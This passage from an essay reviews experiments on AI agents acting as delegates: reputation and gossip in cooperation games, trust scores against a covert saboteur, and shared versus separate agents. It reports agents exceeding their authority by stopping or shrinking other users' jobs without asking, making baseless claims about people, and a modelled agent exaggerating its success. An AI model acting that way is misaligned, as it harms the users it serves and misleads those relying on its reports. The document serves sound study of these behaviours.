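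In a prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated 93% of the time by the end when they could both rate and gossip about each other, compared with 9% when they could do neither. They cooperated 90% of the time with ratings alone and 46% with gossip alone, although the gossip-only result varied widely between runs. The pattern was similar when the agents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme and whether to keep investment agreements. Cooperative agents formed clusters and cut off the ones that cheated.

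The freedom to leave probably explains part of the difference from *CoopEval*, which assigned partners at random. When agents could leave, one with a bad record immediately had fewer partners. Litigants don't have this freedom, since the owner can't refuse to be sued by a contractor with a dishonest delegate. But clients can refuse to hire that delegate, so the same pressure could come from them.

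A real reputation system may also work less well for other reasons. Ren and colleagues told some agents from the start to care about the group. They also asked every agent to describe its own reputation, which may have reminded it to behave well, and they didn't test the effect of these self-descriptions separately from that of other agents' ratings. With only 20 agents, each could soon judge many of the others from experience, so gossip could add little. In a market of thousands, delegates would depend much more on reports from strangers.

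Those reports might also be too favorable. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90% of the gossip was positive. If AI delegates write similarly positive reviews, a registry may collect plenty of praise but few of the warnings that deter betrayal.

### A good name against good conduct

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a reputation matters once the opponent starts to act. Generative AI models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents. Before the first round, the model read that its opponent had a cooperative reputation, a competitive one, or none. The opponent then followed either a generous strategy, which rewarded cooperation and forgave some defections, or an extortionate one, which cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating. After each round, the model saw a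 picture of the opponent's face.

The older models were Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which answer without a separate stage of reasoning. Their cooperation depended on the opponent's strategy, reputation and facial expressions. Cooperation averaged 74.4% against generous opponents and 58.5% against those with a good reputation. It averaged 54.6% when the opponent's expressions signalled cooperation, such as regret after exploiting the model, and 43.6% when they signalled competition. These averages also include people from an earlier experiment. The paper gives 33.4% for both extortionate opponents and those with a bad reputation, so one of the two figures is probably a mistake.

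The newer reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, relied more on what the opponent did. They cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous opponents and 17.7% with extortionate ones, a gap of 73.5 points. They cooperated about 20 points more when the opponent had a good reputation rather than a bad one, and the faces had no clear overall effect.

This means that a delegate's good record can win some trust at the start of a dispute, but its conduct within the dispute soon matters more. A delegate with a bad record can also recover if the exchange has many steps, but if both sides disclose everything at once, the opponent can judge it only by its record.

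The reasoning models also understood the game better. In a variant where cooperating was best whatever the opponent did, the older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer ones always did. An older model might therefore escalate a dispute even when both sides would do better by cooperating.

The models that understood the game better still behaved differently in the last round. Against a generous opponent, Claude 4.6 always cooperated in round 20 and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the opponent had a good reputation, but not if it had a bad one. An opponent that knows which model it faces could plan for its last move, and cooperation could then unravel from the end, as it can in any game with a known last round.

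The models in this study never had to earn or protect a reputation. The reputation labels described the scripted opponents, and de Melo and colleagues cleared each model's memory between games. The results show how models respond to an opponent's reputation, but not whether a model would turn down a gain to protect its own.

### When agents know whom to trust but still can't agree

An accurate record helps only if a delegate knows what to do with it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated 20 projects in a row, each playing the same organisation throughout. A deal needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly tried to make every negotiation fail while posing as an ordinary party with objections. Every project had at least one deal acceptable to the other four.

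After each negotiation, the agents read the transcript and scored each other's trustworthiness from 0 to 1. They carried only these scores into the next negotiation. The researchers tried three scoring methods. In the first, the agent counted good and bad acts, and a standard formula turned the counts into a score. In the second, it followed a fixed checklist, and in the third it chose its own criteria. By the fifth negotiation, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of their assessments.

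This rarely helped them agree unless the researchers also explained how to use the scores. The table gives agreement rates for Grok 4.1 Fast, with ranges across the three methods. The four honest agents included either one or two hard bargainers, who held out for more than their minimum.

| | Two hard bargainers | One hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 41.5% | 45.5% |
| Trust scores alone | 41.0–46.5% | 35.5–45.0% |
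| Trust scores with advice on using them | 50.5–53.5% | 58.0–68.5% |
| Advice, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 36.5% | 49.0% |
| Advice, with random scores | 46.5% | 55.5% |

Advice with random scores raised agreement by 10 points in the second setting. That increase could be due to chance, but some of the 23-point improvement may have come from the advice itself rather than from knowing whom to trust. The best real scores still raised agreement by 13 points more than random ones, a difference that is hard to explain by chance.

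Sarker and colleagues also took the scores that agents had formed without the advice and gave them to agents that had the advice. In the setting with one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points. The scores therefore contained enough information to reach many more deals, but the agents that formed them had failed to use it.

This is because the saboteur voted against most deals, and the voting rule then required all four honest agents to accept. Often one of them blocked the deal by holding out for a better offer. These agents usually knew who the saboteur was, but they noticed in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's opposition made their own vote decisive. With the advice, Grok more often accepted good offers from parties it trusted. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok with some methods, but it often ignored its own scores and gained less.

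Tomašev and colleagues distinguish an agent's reputation (its public record) from trust (the private threshold that someone sets for a particular task). The owner in the kitchen dispute needs to give his delegate such a threshold. In the litigation game, for example, he could tell it to disclose if it thinks the other side is more than 57% likely to disclose too. If a registry supplied only a score, the model would have to set the threshold itself.

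The scores also led agents to distrust some honest parties. When Gemini used the checklist, most of its votes on distrusted agents' proposals were on those from honest hard bargainers, not the saboteur. A delegate that makes fair but frequent objections could be distrusted in the same way. The saboteur lost little by being distrusted, because it wanted deadlock. Like the debtor who gains from delay, such a party isn't deterred by the threat of losing the other side's cooperation.

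### One agent for everyone, or one each

In these experiments, each party has its own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether users would do better to share one. The users wanted different things from a limited resource but had room to compromise. The study compared a single agent serving all the users with a team of agents, one per user, that could send messages.

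| Share of the best possible result | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers waiting to merge code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Urgent patients at a full clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In a fourth setting, groups placed a shared food order or made a booking, and one person had a special request. A single agent met the request about twice as often as a team did.

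Much of the trouble came from inaction and missing information rather than selfishness. When more researchers shared the computing budget, fewer of their agents did anything. In the fourth setting, the agent that placed the order had been sent the special request in 94–99% of cases, but had it in view at the crucial moment in only 47–67%. It was far more likely to honour the request when it had it in view.

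In a dispute, such failures would look like defection. Suppose the owner's delegate asks for the ventilation emails and the contractor's delegate closes the exchange before reading the message. The owner's side sees an ignored request and retaliates in the next dispute. This is the kind of error that started Carr and Dunn's feud, and a neutral host could prevent it with little effort. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked agents from placing an order until they had read their messages, 73.1% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 45.5% when the runs were repeated without the block.

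Other behaviour is harder to excuse. In the fourth setting, more than half of the Claude teams' runs contained at least one baseless claim about a person. Claude Opus 5 judged which claims were baseless, including those made by its own teams, and the study did not check its judgements against human ones. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other researchers' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. An opponent would want to see such differences in a delegate's record.

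The comparison doesn't support giving both sides of a lawsuit the same delegate. The shared agent did well partly because it saw every request, and its users had little reason to hide anything from it. The contractor would not upload its engineer's email to an agent that also worked for the owner unless it had already decided to disclose the email. A shared agent also can't press for a higher award for one client without failing the other. Better instructions can also close the gap between separate agents and a shared one. In the clinic, telling separate agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on what they heard from other callers raised Opus 5's success to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

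Delegates on opposing sides will therefore probably need shared procedures, such as a common timetable and a rule that both must read everything before an exchange closes. It might make sense for one neutral agent to run these while each client keeps its own delegate. Coordination is sometimes easier. The sellers' agents kept prices high without talking to each other, but they only had to watch a few prices, whereas delegates in a dispute have to keep track of files, requests and objections.

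### The closest existing test

No experiment above meets all the conditions for reputation to work as Gilson and Mnookin describe. Clients with a single dispute must be able to choose between delegates that will keep working after it ends, and those delegates must have something to lose. Clients must also be able to ask their delegate to betray the other side, because a reputation has to withstand that pressure.

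| | Did the agents have principals? | Did a bad record cost them anything? | Could anyone re-instruct them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | No, each played for its own points | Yes, later partners could see it and defect | No |
| Ren and colleagues | No | Yes, others could cut them off | No |
| De Melo and colleagues | No | No, only the scripted opponents had reputations | No |
| Sarker and colleagues | Only in name, as each played an organisation | Yes, others rejected more of their proposals, though the saboteur wanted deadlock | No, roles stayed fixed |
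| Paliskara and colleagues | Yes, simulated users with requests | No, nothing carried over to the next run | Patients could add facts, but nobody tested a change of orders |

*CoopEval* comes closest to testing whether representatives with reputations can sustain cooperation that their clients could not. In one part of the study, agents meet a series of opponents who can see their records. In another, simulated users move to better models. In Croson and Mnookin's experiment at Harvard, real people chose an agent for one game, but the agents had no careers to protect. Neither study included a case where one party gained from a betrayal while another lost its reputation.

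*The Confidence Game* (2026) presents a mathematical model of an AI agent that can exaggerate its chance of succeeding at a task. Exaggerating may win it the fee for the current task, but a failure makes the client less likely to hire it again. Much like a lawyer with a reputation bond, this agent has a client who can refuse to hire it and future income to lose. However, it has no opponent, so its reputation protects only the client. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which people bargained more fairly when they acted through an agent they had programmed. These agents had real principals but no reputations.

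A search for an experiment that combined one-time clients, lasting delegates and free choice between them found none, although one may exist.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could build the missing test from the litigation game. Each client would be a person with a single $100 dispute, who is paid according to the result and then leaves. Clients would get a short case file with at least one damaging document. They would choose a delegate by price and record, see whom the other side had chosen, and have one chance to switch before the two sides exchanged documents.

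The delegates would keep their names and records through many disputes. Since a language model has no income, another participant would have to own each delegate, collect its fees and decide which orders it refuses. The client could privately ask for a document to be left out and offer the owner a bonus for omitting it. The opponent would see only imperfect signs that something was missing, and would then file a public report.

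The theory predicts that owners with more disputes ahead of them will be less willing to cheat. Suppose a trusted delegate earns $5 extra per dispute, and a betrayal has an 80% chance of becoming known and ending that premium. Cheating then carries an expected loss of $4 for each future dispute. The client gains $20 by hiding the document, so it might offer the owner $15. An owner with two disputes left should accept, since the expected loss is $8, while an owner with 20 left should refuse, since the expected loss is $80. If both groups of owners behaved alike, something other than the reputation bond would explain their choices.

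The researchers would also need to change one feature at a time.

| Change | What a difference in disclosure would show |
|---|---|
| Clients exchange documents themselves | Whether delegates help at all |
| Delegates get a new name after every dispute | Whether their records matter |
| Chance assigns the delegates | Whether clients' choices matter |
| Clients can't send private orders | How much cooperation client pressure destroys |
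| Each delegate has few opponents or many | Whether a record works among near-strangers |
| A new model replaces the old one under the same name | Whether opponents should still trust the record |

The first comparison is essential because the question is whether delegates sustain cooperation that their clients could not. If the clients would have disclosed to each other anyway, mutual disclosure between their delegates would prove little.

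The main results should be how often damaging documents reach the other side and what clients earn after fees, not how many disputes settle. The case files should resemble real disputes, because a model that recognises a familiar game may just give the textbook answer. The models in *CoopEval* did best in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because it appeared so often in their training data.

About 170 independent disputes in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in disclosure from 40% to 55%. But disputes in the same market aren't independent, because one exposed betrayal changes how everyone treats that delegate afterwards. The researchers would therefore have to run and compare many separate markets, which would make the experiment much larger than the one at Harvard.
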